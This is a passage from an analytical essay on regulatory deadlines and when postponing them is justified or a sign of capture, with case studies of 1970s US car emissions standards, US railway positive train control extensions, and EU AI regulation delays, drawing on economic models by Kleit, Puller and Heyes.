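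The legislators also postponed duties for which the Commission had never requested a standard. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, its request covered the requirements for the systems themselves, the supplier's quality management and the assessment procedure. It didn't cover the duties of organisations that use the systems, such as an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to do this, but it does need to know whether the system is high-risk. The late guidelines may therefore justify a delay of a few months, but they don't explain a delay until December 2027.

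Legislators sometimes let a broad duty take effect without waiting for a standard, as they did in the same regulation. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Suppliers of general image generators must take "reasonable and adequate" precautions against such use, and the recitals give only examples. The companies had a little over four months from the regulation's entry into force to work out which precautions would be enough.

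## Why an industry that has not prepared can win a postponement: US car emissions

European suppliers of high-risk AI could blame a late committee for some of their unreadiness. But firms that are unready because they chose not to spend money on preparing may still win a postponement. When the compliance date arrives, forcing an unprepared industry to comply can harm the public more than giving it another year. Firms that foresee this have less reason to prepare. A government's threat to enforce a deadline may therefore not be worth carrying out when the day comes, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*.

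The problem is especially serious for a *technology-forcing standard*, a rule that requires performance no available product achieves. The legislature relies on firms to invent something in time, and only the firms know how hard they are trying. In the best-known example, the US Congress told carmakers in 1970 to cut two pollutants from new cars by 90%, and the carmakers won several postponements before they complied.

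### What an unprepared firm can expect

*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) models a firm that can meet a standard in two ways. It can prepare early, for example by redesigning its engines years ahead, or comply at the last minute, for example by withdrawing its dirtiest models from sale. Early preparation of *F* units costs *aF*², and last-minute compliance of *H* units costs *bH*², with *b* greater than *a*. With either method, each further unit costs more than the one before, so the cheapest plan uses some of both. Each unit of the standard is worth *v* to society.

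Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and *v* is 12, in millions of dollars. The firm should continue with each kind of effort until the next unit would cost $12 million. It prepares 6 units early and adds 2 at the end, so the best standard is 8. That standard is worth $96 million and costs the firm $48 million, so the net benefit is $48 million.

If the firm reaches the compliance date without having prepared at all, it would have to do all 8 units at the last minute to meet the standard, at a cost of $192 million. Enforcing the standard would leave society $96 million worse off than having no rule. Relaxing it to 2 units would leave society $12 million better off than having no rule, so a government that considers only that day will relax it.

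The firm then spends $12 million instead of $48 million. Preparing would have gained it nothing, because a government that grants relief sets the standard two units above whatever the firm has prepared.

In practice a firm can't be sure of relief. Let *p* be the probability it expects. Another unit of preparation costs about 2*aF*, and it saves money only if the government enforces the standard *S*, in which case it cuts the last-minute bill by about 2*b*(*S* − *F*). The firm therefore prepares until 2*aF* equals (1 − *p*) × 2*b*(*S* − *F*). Compared with the best plan, it does only this share of the early preparation:

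*k* = (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *p*))

| Chance of relief the firm expects | Early preparation | Net benefit if the government enforces | Net benefit if it relaxes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $48m | $48m |
| 50% | 4.8 | $42m | $47m |
| 90% | 1.8 | −$21m | $31m |
| Certain | 0 | −$96m | $12m |

A 50% chance of relief reduces the firm's preparation by only a fifth, because last-minute compliance is so expensive that the firm still prepares in case relief is denied. Preparation falls sharply only when the firm is nearly certain of relief.

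In the last row, the government is right to relax the standard when the decision comes, but society ends up with $12 million instead of $48 million. This can happen even if no official favours the industry. Anyone who examined only the final decision would find it sensible, because the firm caused the loss years earlier by not preparing.

### How a reputation for enforcing restores preparation

Kleit points out that American carmakers did eventually install pollution controls. No such rule could work if firms were sure that being unprepared would win them a postponement, but he argues that they are uncertain whether the agency or the president will decide. In his model, the agency always wants to enforce the standard because the congressional committee that oversees its budget fought for it. The president considers the whole country's welfare and would rather relax the standard for an unprepared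 firm. But he may be too busy or too weak to overrule the agency, and the firm doesn't know whether he can.

The firm faces a standard in each of two periods. If the president grants relief from the first, the firm learns that he can overrule the agency and prepares nothing for the second. In the example, this costs society up to $36 million in the second period. If the president values a dollar in that period at 96 cents today, he loses about $35 million by revealing his power. He will therefore let the agency enforce the first standard unless relief would save more than that, which happens only if the firm has prepared less than about 2.6 of the 6 units.

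A firm that falls slightly short will therefore get no relief and have to pay for expensive last-minute work, so a firm does best to either prepare fully or miss the standard by a wide margin. Kleit calculates that, with these costs, a firm will prepare fully for the first standard if it thinks there is less than a 44% chance that the president can overrule the agency. A president who faces an election may care much less about the next period. If he values a dollar in that period at only 19 cents, the threshold falls to about 16%. Kleit concludes that a government may have to be less "reasonable" to make firms believe its deadlines.

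The model leaves out lobbying because it assumes the firm cannot change its chance of relief. In practice, a firm that lobbies successfully can be more confident of relief. It then prepares less, which makes relief look more sensible when the deadline arrives. A trade association can help bring about a postponement by convincing its members early that the deadline will move.

### Why firms limit research, and when one breaks ranks

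In Kleit's model the government knows the firm's costs. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) studies the case in which the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. Disappointing results might then mean either that the problem is hard or that the firms haven't tried. If the firms' research succeeds, the regulator learns that it can demand more, so firms that decide jointly how much research to do will do too little. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

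A single firm may have the opposite incentive. Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006) models a regulator that watches firms' research and then sets one standard for all of them. A firm that makes a breakthrough will face a stricter standard, but so will its rivals, who may find it much more expensive to meet.

Puller compared simulated markets with one firm and with two. When the regulator was free to revise the standard, a monopolist did no research, and the rule achieved 83% of the possible welfare gain. When the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, the rule achieved 98%. With two competing firms, the rule achieved 99% without commitment and 100% with it. Commitment hardly mattered there because if either firm had held back on research, the other could have gone ahead and raised its rival's costs.

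This works only if the innovator can keep its technology to itself. When 80% of each firm's research leaked to the other, neither firm did any research. The outcome also depends on the difference in the firms' compliance costs. If one firm's costs are somewhat higher, the regulator lowers the standard to keep it in the market, and its rival gains little by doing more research. If the gap is larger, the leader may do enough research to win a standard that drives the other firm out. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the cost and demand functions he chose, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

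Firms have sometimes behaved this way. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter standards. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported the treaty that phased those chemicals out. These firms helped introduce cleaner products, but their motive was similar to the one behind entry-barrier capture.

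American carmakers had already shown how an industry can prevent a firm from acting on its own. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a volume of hearings, reprints a confidential Justice Department memorandum on the years before 1970. Its writers alleged that carmakers had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and shared their patents under a joint licence. In Puller's terms, the licence meant that every discovery leaked to every rival.

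The agreement came under strain in 1964. The trade association publicly offered California exhaust controls on 1967 models, although Ford was preparing to fit them a year earlier. Chrysler had already built cars with its own system for Los Angeles County, which decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible. Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers" by taking the good publicity and the sales. That summer California approved several devices, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models. The makers, who had been able to move faster than they had said, announced that they would comply.

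The memorandum is a prosecutor's account, and a 1969 consent decree ended the case before a court could test its claims. But it quotes the companies' own documents, and it suggests Yao's assumption that the industry chooses its research jointly was realistic for the 1960s.

### The deadline for 1975 cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, which are unburned fuel, by at least 90% from 1970 levels. The compliance date was the 1975 model year. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress let the head of EPA suspend the 1975 standards once, for one year, if four conditions held:

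- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the company had shown that effective technology was not available in time;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

The second condition addresses Kleit's problem by denying relief to a firm that hasn't tried. The last two have a drawback, because a carmaker whose research succeeded would weaken its own case for a suspension, and probably its competitors' cases too.

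Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, followed by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, turned them all down in May. No maker had yet run a car for the required 50,000 miles within the limits, but he judged that they still had time to succeed.

His refusal pushed carmakers to prepare. Most planned to use a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that burns off pollutants. At the end of May the head of Chrysler's emissions work told colleagues that they had to choose a type of catalyst within ten days. Chrysler then put off the choice until September, partly to test a kind that was expected to be cheaper. Because it could not be sure of a postponement, the industry as a whole ordered factories and tooling before it had finished the designs, so that it could still put catalysts on every 1975 car.

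The four American companies went to court, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. It held that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might stop car production, while an extra year of dirtier cars would have a "relatively modest" effect on the air. EPA could therefore refuse only if it had a high degree of confidence that the makers could comply.

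This is the calculation in the last row of the table above, which compares the immediate harm of enforcing a deadline with the immediate harm of postponing it. It leaves out what firms learn from a postponement about the next deadline. The court also shifted the risk of uncertainty to EPA. Congress had required the companies to show that the technology was unavailable, but EPA now had to be nearly sure that it was available.

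### The decision of April 1973

Ruckelshaus held more than two weeks of new hearings, and American Motors joined the applicants. His staff then estimated the share of each maker's cars, by sales, that could pass the 1975 test: 93% for GM, 55% for Ford, 26% each for American Motors and International Harvester, and none for Chrysler. The total was at least 66%, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to meet demand for new cars. To satisfy the court, the staff had chosen figures they were 95% sure the makers would reach or exceed, so the true shares were probably higher.

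Some makers had already met the standard. Every Honda that EPA tested passed easily because its engine burned fuel more cleanly, without needing a catalyst. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, had passed with a rotary engine, although it used 15 to 17% more fuel than a conventional one. Six cars in GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them were still within the limits.

American firms could not switch to engines like Honda's by 1975. Ruckelshaus thought converting their factories would take well over five years. He also said that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the standard if the companies had begun work on such engines early in 1971, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight. He did not find that their slow start showed bad faith.

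On 11 April 1973 he granted the suspension and set interim standards.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal standard for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original standard for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

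In effect, this was a phase-in by region. Ruckelshaus expected every conventional car sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, to need a catalyst, while most models elsewhere could do without one. Starting with California made every company learn to produce catalysts, whereas a single intermediate standard for the whole country would have forced them mainly on the least advanced makers. The interim standards also resemble the relief in Kleit's model, where the government lowers the standard to what firms can still reach instead of abandoning it.

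Ruckelshaus's main reason for the postponement was the risk of production failures. Makers normally try new parts on some models first, but they had skipped this step to keep to the schedule. GM stressed the danger most. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted such warnings from companies that wanted a delay, but two suppliers of catalyst parts gave similar warnings, although they stood to lose sales from one. He also argued that if production stopped, drivers would keep older, dirtier cars for longer.

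This was good evidence for some delay, but the fears proved exaggerated. The Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), which reprints an article from the magazine *Science*, reports that GM put catalysts on 85% of its 1975 cars, far more than the looser limits required. GM had found that it could retune the engines to save fuel, and the savings more than covered the cost of the catalyst. GM could therefore produce catalysts on a large scale in the first year, although it was the best prepared of the American makers and was building them to an easier standard.

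Ruckelshaus told the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works that the suspension would not significantly harm air quality. But of the 25 regions that needed traffic restrictions to control carbon monoxide, his staff expected no measurable difference in seven, which implies that the other 18 would have measurably dirtier air than under the original standard. For smog from hydrocarbons, they expected no measurable difference in 21 of 26 regions.

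### Chrysler and the test of good faith

Chrysler most closely resembled the unprepared firm Kleit describes. It had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emissions control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it passed over Engelhard, whose catalysts had performed best in Chrysler's own tests, and signed an agreement with a supplier whose catalyst it had not yet tried in a car. Ruckelshaus concluded that price had been a dominant influence on the choice, which saved about $5 a car.

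Chrysler had a partial defence. Relative to its market share, it spent about as much on emissions research as American Motors, and its new supplier had a good reputation. Engelhard had also been slow to provide samples of its latest catalyst. But Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had given up some technical progress to save money, and he had "serious reservations" about its good faith.

He nevertheless ruled that Chrysler had passed the test. His deciding reason, he wrote, was that a negative finding could force the company to close in 1975, hurting its workers and suppliers. Congress had written a condition to punish firms that didn't prepare, but the punishment was too severe to use against a large employer. A fine on each car would have been easier to impose.

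GM's behaviour is harder to explain with Puller's model. 93% of GM's sales were likely to pass and none of Chrysler's were, so GM might have gained by asking EPA to keep the original date. One reason it didn't may be that independent suppliers sold catalysts to anyone, so GM could not have kept its lead for long. It may also have expected EPA to protect Chrysler, as the regulator in the model does when one firm lags moderately behind. GM also faced a real risk of production failures, which the model leaves out.

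### The later postponements

The act allowed EPA to suspend the 1975 standards only once, and Senator Jennings Randolph, who chaired the committee, said at the April hearing that there could be no further postponement. But Congress could still change the act. In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo had made fuel economy a priority, it postponed the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits to 1977 models and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978 models. It also let EPA grant another one-year suspension.

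The makers asked for a postponement at once. According to the Congressional Record, they also used EPA's hearings in early 1975 to argue for a five-year freeze of the interim standards, starting with 1977 models. They said that stricter limits would cost jobs and fuel and leave too little money for developing better engines. By then, research by EPA and studies by the National Academy of Sciences had left little doubt that the original limits were technically feasible. Earlier in the decade the makers had argued mainly that they could not comply, but now they emphasized cost more.

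EPA granted the second suspension in March 1975, partly because it feared that catalysts would release sulphuric acid. The hazard was new and uncertain, but the carmakers had not invented it. The *Science* article quotes an EPA researcher who already thought people had overestimated the risk.

By the summer of 1977 carmakers were about to start producing 1978 models that did not meet the limits. Congress could let them break the law, stop them from selling new cars, or change the dates. In August it moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, five and six years after the original date. For nitrogen oxides it set a limit of 1.0 gram per mile from 1981, two and a half times the original figure. The carmakers had asked for a freeze through 1981, and for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide they got it for the first three of the five years.

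The public still got part of the law's benefit during the delay. According to the *Science* article, the interim standards for 1975 and 1976 had already achieved 83% of the intended cut in emissions, so later postponements delayed only the last and most expensive part. By 1981 almost every new American car had a catalytic converter.

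## A deadline that was moved and then met: automatic braking on US railways

American railways, like the carmakers, had to install technology that wasn't ready, and they too won more time shortly before their deadline. In 2008 Congress gave them seven years to fit automatic braking. In 2015 it added three years, with a possible two more, and the railways finished in December 2020, two days before the final deadline.

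### How the system stops a train

*Positive train control* (PTC) brakes a train when its driver fails to. Equipment beside the track reports the state of signals and switches, and a central office sends speed limits and each train's permission to proceed. A computer on the locomotive compares this information with the train's position and speed. If the train is approaching a red signal too fast, the computer warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

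The law requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and accidents in which a train enters a work zone or runs through a switch left in the wrong position. PTC does not protect trespassers or people hit at level crossings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), those two groups made up about 95% of the 7,695 rail deaths in the ten years to February 2016.

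Railways had to make their systems work together because they run trains on one another's tracks. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) mentions one large freight company with 260 other railways operating on its lines. The freight companies' system located trains by satellite, while Amtrak, the national passenger railway, used devices embedded in the track between Boston and Washington. A locomotive that crossed from one network to the other had to work with both systems. A railway could therefore finish its own work and still have to wait for other railways to finish theirs.

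### From the first recommendation to the law

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, responded in 1970 by asking the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, to study whether it could require automatic train control. By 1987 the board was asking the FRA to require it.

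The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) preferred to encourage railways to install the technology voluntarily. According to its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), it put about $40 million into prototypes after 1994. Many of the prototypes worked, but the companies judged a national system too expensive. The FRA also feared that a costly requirement would make passenger railways cut services, pushing travellers into less safe forms of transport.

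Congress was already considering a PTC requirement when, on 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people, and the president signed the law 34 days later. It required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on busy freight lines that carried chlorine and other poisonous gases. Trains magazine reported that James Hall, a former chairman of the safety board, later said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to make Congress act.

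### A rule that cost twenty times its benefits

The railways had a strong economic argument against the requirement. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives FRA's own forecast for the first 20 years.

| Discount rate | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million |
| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million |

The Congressional Research Service cites FRA estimates of $90 million a year in safety benefits and $850 million a year for maintenance. By these estimates, postponing the rule for a year would have benefited society even if the railways had already bought all the equipment, because the delay would have saved more than nine times as much in maintenance as it lost in safety benefits.

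FRA based its safety estimate on past accidents, so the estimate could miss a rare disaster worse than any on record, such as a large chlorine leak in a city. In 2005 a leak after a collision killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. FRA also thought train control might eventually bring $4 billion a year in business benefits, mainly by letting railways run more trains on the same track. But those gains depended on a more advanced system that the railways chose not to install.

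High costs are a better reason to narrow a rule than to delay it, and the railways got a narrower rule as well as a delay. In 2012 FRA let them leave out lines that would no longer carry passengers or poisonous gases by the end of 2015. Congressional researchers estimated that this removed about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. FRA also gave some small railways until 2020 to equip their locomotives.

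### Why most railways expected to be late

GAO interviewed 29 railways in 2015. Twenty expected to finish one to five years after the deadline, and three couldn't give a date. Five expected to have PTC working on their own tracks in time, and one was exempt because its trains ran slowly.

PTC needed more than 20 major components, and nobody had designed or tested any of them to work with so many others. The freight companies had expected a final version of their central-office server in 2014, but it was still in testing a year later. Only two suppliers made these servers. One small railway had trouble getting suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened. Another found thousands of defects during tests, and fixing one part could mean retesting others. A single-track commuter railway could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour periods at night.

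Some of the delay came from regulators. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required environmental and historic reviews. The commission asked them to stop, and they lost at least a year while it worked out a faster review procedure. Neither the railways nor FRA had foreseen the problem. FRA also had only 13 technical specialists for the whole programme. It took about seven months to review the first safety plan, and such plans can exceed 5,000 pages.

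Most of this evidence came from the railways, and 27 of the 29 wanted an extension. But the radio regulator confirmed the problem with the poles, and Amtrak's inspector general separately reported radio interference and very little time for testing. By the end of 2014 the freight companies had also fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011, with 9,936 still to do. Unlike the unprepared firm in Kleit's model, they had paid for much of the work before they knew whether Congress would give them more time.

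GAO also criticised FRA's oversight. Railways sent the agency yearly progress reports, but some left out the obstacles they faced, and FRA officials admitted that the reports didn't let them follow individual companies. The railways had filed their installation plans by 2010 and didn't revise them when they fell behind. In 2012 they asked FRA whether it could approve a plan that ended after 2015. FRA said it could, but only on condition that Congress changed the deadline. A railway that admitted it would be late therefore had no valid plan, which left FRA without a realistic schedule to enforce. In May 2015, seven months before the deadline, the agency set up a task force to track each railway.

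### How the railways won the extension

The industry had been seeking more time for years. In 2012 the Senate passed a bill that would have allowed one-year extensions until the end of 2018, and a House committee approved an extension until the end of 2020. Congress dropped both proposals that year but used the same two dates in its 2015 extension.

Congress was considering another extension on 12 May 2015, when an Amtrak train entered a 50-mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. The safety board said PTC would have prevented the crash. The Senate still included an extension in a transport bill it passed in July, and a separate House bill followed on 30 September.

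In September several large freight railways warned that without an extension they would stop passenger trains and shipments of poisonous gases on lines that lacked PTC. Some said they might stop all traffic on those lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension* quotes the committee's chairman, John Thune, predicting a "chaotic situation" that would do more economic harm than the recent backlog at West Coast ports.

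The warning had a legal basis, since running trains on those lines would have broken the law. Some railways also feared larger claims after an accident. But the companies could have kept running trains and risked the fines. FRA had given $25,000 as an example of the penalty for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. The extension became law on 29 October, so we don't know whether the companies would have stopped.

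GAO's findings gave the committee good reason to support some extra time, but not the kind of extension Congress chose. Since 2013 GAO had suggested letting FRA extend the deadline for individual lines when a railway could show the need. The four largest freight companies preferred a single extension for every railway. Their trade association argued that the first railway to finish would suffer the system's early faults while its competitors ran normally.

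The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobbying undercuts deadline for train safety* (2015) reports that the industry had spent $316 million on lobbying since 2008 and given more than $24 million to congressional campaigns. Bill Shuster, who introduced the House extension bill, had received $446,079 from the industry since 2001. The Intercept's *After Amtrak Disaster, Rail Firms Ramp Up Lobbying to Delay Safety Regulations* (2015) found that CSX, a large freight company, increased its lobbying spending by about half after the Philadelphia crash, to $883,108, and listed the deadline as a priority. These sums also cover other issues, so they don't show how much the railways spent on the extension alone.

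The extension also had support from people who didn't depend on the industry. The Obama administration had asked for power to grant extensions case by case. Shuster's bill had 156 cosponsors, 56 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act of 2015* (2015). Most railways were years from finishing, so Congress would probably have granted some delay without the lobbying. The industry more plausibly influenced the choice of a blanket three-year extension, which gave railways the same new date regardless of their progress.

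### The accidents in the meantime

By January 2021 the safety board had investigated 154 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, in which 305 people died and 6,883 were injured, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* (2021). In October 2015 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported the board's count as 145 accidents and 288 deaths. The difference of 17 deaths is a rough estimate of how many people died because of the postponement, though the board may also have added some older accidents to its list.

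People also died in preventable accidents during the original lead-in period. In testimony titled *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, the board's chairman counted 29 deaths in such accidents in the ten years after the law passed (Sumwalt, 2018). At least 15 of them came before the original deadline, including the eight in Philadelphia.

Two fatal crashes after that deadline show different effects of the delay. In December 2017, an Amtrak train on its first regular trip over a new route near DuPont, Washington, took a 30-mph curve at 78 mph and derailed from a bridge onto a motorway, killing three passengers. The track had PTC equipment, but the system wasn't working yet. Under the original deadline, the route would have needed a working system before it opened to passengers.

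The second crash, at Cayce, South Carolina, in February 2018, happened partly because of the installation work. CSX had suspended its signals while it upgraded them for PTC, so trains ran on a dispatcher's permission. A crew left a switch set for a siding, and an Amtrak train was diverted into a parked freight train, killing two Amtrak employees. An earlier deadline would have made this kind of risk arise sooner but would not have removed it. The safety board urged FRA to make trains slow down at switches where signals were suspended, but FRA proposed only voluntary guidance.

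### What was different about the second deadline

The 2015 extension moved the compliance date to 31 December 2018 and gave FRA more to enforce along the way.

| | First deadline | Second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Installation plans | Filed by 2010 and left to go out of date | New plans by January 2016, with milestones for equipment, radio spectrum and staff training |
| Progress reports | Yearly, often lacking detail | Yearly and quarterly, with figures for locomotives, track and trained staff |
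| Further time | Only if Congress changed the law | Up to two years from FRA, for railways that met six conditions |

To qualify for the two extra years, a railway had to install all its equipment, acquire its radio spectrum and train its staff. It then had to submit a schedule that ended by 31 December 2020 and certify that it would comply by the date it had chosen. A sixth condition depended on the type of railway. Large freight companies and Amtrak had to have PTC running, at least in trial service with regular trains, on more than half of the track that needed it. Commuter and small railways had to begin trial service on one section or meet a substitute condition approved by FRA.

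These conditions rewarded preparation, because a railway now had to do most of the work before it could ask for more time. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, a carmaker weakened its case for a suspension if its research succeeded.

FRA could also see which railways were falling behind. GAO told the Senate in March 2018 that between 7 and 19 of the 29 commuter railways might neither finish by the end of the year nor qualify for an extension by starting trial service (Fleming, 2018, *Positive Train Control*). Fourteen planned to begin field tests less than a year before the deadline, although FRA estimated that these tests took at least a year.

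Some railways qualified for an extension under easier terms. In a second statement that October, Fleming reported that only 8 of the 28 commuter railways still covered by the law had begun trial service by June. Of the 21 passenger railways that expected an extension for themselves or the owner of their track, more than half planned to use substitute conditions. Eight intended to offer ordinary field tests instead of trial service. The law allowed this, but doing so left the slowest part of testing until 2019 or later.

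In February 2019 Jennifer Homendy, a member of the safety board, told CNN (2019) that there should be no more extensions, and Congress granted none. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

### How much the milestones helped

The railways might have finished by then without the milestones. In 2015, most of the railways GAO interviewed forecast that they would finish between 2016 and 2020, and several said their schedules would stay the same whether or not Congress moved the deadline. By the end of 2016, CSX had spent $1.8 billion of an expected $2.4 billion, and Union Pacific $2.3 billion of $2.9 billion. Suppliers also had time to correct their software, and the government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

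The milestones probably mattered most for commuter railways. In June 2018 PTC was operating on 66% of the required freight routes but only 2% of the passenger network. FRA warned that three of the larger commuter railways, in California, Maryland and New Jersey, might not qualify for an extension because they had installed less than 90% of their equipment. Before 2015 it lacked the information to give such a warning. The threat of losing the two-year extension gave these railways a reason to install the rest by the end of 2018, although nobody can say how fast they would have worked otherwise.

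A compulsory deadline seems to have mattered more than the steps towards it. Fourteen years of encouragement before 2008 had produced only prototypes and a few local installations. After the law passed, the freight companies equipped thousands of locomotives, even though FRA's oversight was weak and most of the companies were on course to miss the first deadline.

The network they completed was also smaller than the one planned in 2015, when GAO reported that the requirement covered about 68,000 route miles. Sumwalt told Congress that even full compliance would leave about 60% of the national rail network without PTC, including more than 1,400 miles used by Amtrak passenger trains.

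## How to tell a justified delay from capture

The railways lobbied hard for their extension, but they also had technical problems that auditors and the radio regulator confirmed. Many delays have a similar mixture of causes. They are harder to judge because even a regulator that cares only about the public may sometimes do better by promising to move slowly.

### A regulator that waits on purpose

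*Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes 1995) models an agency that must tighten a pollution standard whenever someone invents a cheaper way to meet it. The law requires the agency to tighten the standard until one more unit of protection would cost as much as it is worth, but the agency can choose how long to wait after the invention. It announces this wait, in effect a lead-in period, before the polluting firm and an outside engineering company each decide how much to spend on research.

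Suppose the firm pays $24 million to meet the present standard, and a new technology would cut that to $16 million. Once the technology exists, the agency will tighten the standard, which is worth another $24 million to the public. Meeting the stricter standard costs $36 million with the new technology and $54 million with the old. If the outsider alone has the technology, it can charge the firm the full savings. The table shows what a successful invention is worth, before research costs, if the agency waits to tighten the standard for none, half or all of the firm's production period.

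| Gain from inventing | No wait | Half the period | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, if the outsider fails | −$12m | −$2m | $8m |
| Firm, if the outsider also succeeds | $18m | $13m | $8m |
| Outsider, if the firm fails | $18m | $13m | $8m |
| Society, whoever succeeds | $12m | $10m | $8m |

If the agency did not wait to tighten the standard, a firm that faces no outside competition would lose $12 million by succeeding in its research, because its own invention would bring a stricter standard. It would therefore do no research. This is the ratchet effect that Yao studied. If the agency promises to wait for the whole period, the firm can keep the $8 million saving, so it has a reason to do the research. Society would gain more from an immediate tightening, but only if somebody makes the invention. Heyes compares the wait to a patent, under which society also gives up some immediate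 benefit to encourage invention.

Outside developers have the opposite interest. They earn most when a strict standard makes their technology indispensable, so a longer wait always reduces their research. That weakens one of the firm's reasons to do its own research, which is to avoid having to pay an outsider. Heyes therefore finds that a longer wait can either raise or lower the firm's research. In the example, if the outsider's chance of success stays the same, a longer wait raises the firm's research only when that chance is below two thirds.

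The wait benefits society only if it improves the firm's research decisions by enough to outweigh the delay in protection and the lost outside research. Heyes concludes that slowness isn't necessarily evidence of incompetence or capture, which follows from the model. The model doesn't support his stronger claim that delay will "in general" be an efficient response, because it gives conditions under which waiting benefits society without showing that they usually hold.

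The model has one polluting firm and one outside developer, who receives the whole saving. Heyes leaves out discounting and assumes that everyone knows the costs and the chances of success. He acknowledges that in an industry with many firms, an inventor could also earn money by selling its technology to the others, so it would have a reason to do research even without a delay. He also notes that a firm might hide a successful invention.

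Heyes's most important assumption is that the agency commits to the wait before the research begins, so the firm profits from the wait only if there is an invention. In Kleit's model, by contrast, the government postpones the compliance date for a firm that has no invention. Heyes's argument can therefore justify a long lead-in period set in advance, but not a last-minute postponement for firms that have not met the standard.

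### What a claim of capture has to prove

A slow regulator may be acting in the public interest, so a critic who alleges capture needs evidence beyond the delay itself. Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof that requires the critic to define the public interest in a way others can test and dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

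Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, comes closest to meeting this standard, but they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete even there. They admit that such a demanding test may miss some real capture, but consider unfounded accusations the more common mistake.

Even defining the public interest is difficult when a deadline is postponed. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency moves a date that Congress set. But Congress itself postponed the deadline for train braking and, from 1974, the deadlines for car emissions. If the latest statute always defines the public interest, a postponement by Congress can never be capture.

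The alternative is to compare costs and benefits, and for train braking the two methods give opposite answers. If the 2008 law is the measure of the public interest, the extension went against it. But the regulator itself forecast that the rule would cost about twenty times as much as its benefits were worth, so by that measure a delay served the public. A critic has to choose one of these measures and defend it before arguing that lobbying corrupted the decision.

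Causation is also hard to establish. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that an agency's decisions can match an industry's wishes for reasons other than capture, such as when the industry and the public want the same thing. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* lists laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence as other possible causes of policies that favour one group. Any of these could delay a standard without help from the companies that benefit.

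Who makes the accusation also matters. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used data on 41 FDA rules and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they have lost. A campaign group may still be right to complain about a postponement, but the documents it produces are better evidence than its complaint.

### Elections as a rival explanation

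American coal mining illustrates how elections can produce the same pattern as capture. Congress has generally passed new mine safety laws after accidents that made the news. Critics say that the industry dominates the Mine Safety and Health Administration the rest of the time. *Review of Federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's Performance*, published in 2006 by the Democratic staff of a House committee, accused the agency of "consistent abdication" of its duties from 2001 to 2005. One of its first headings said that industry filled the agency's top positions.

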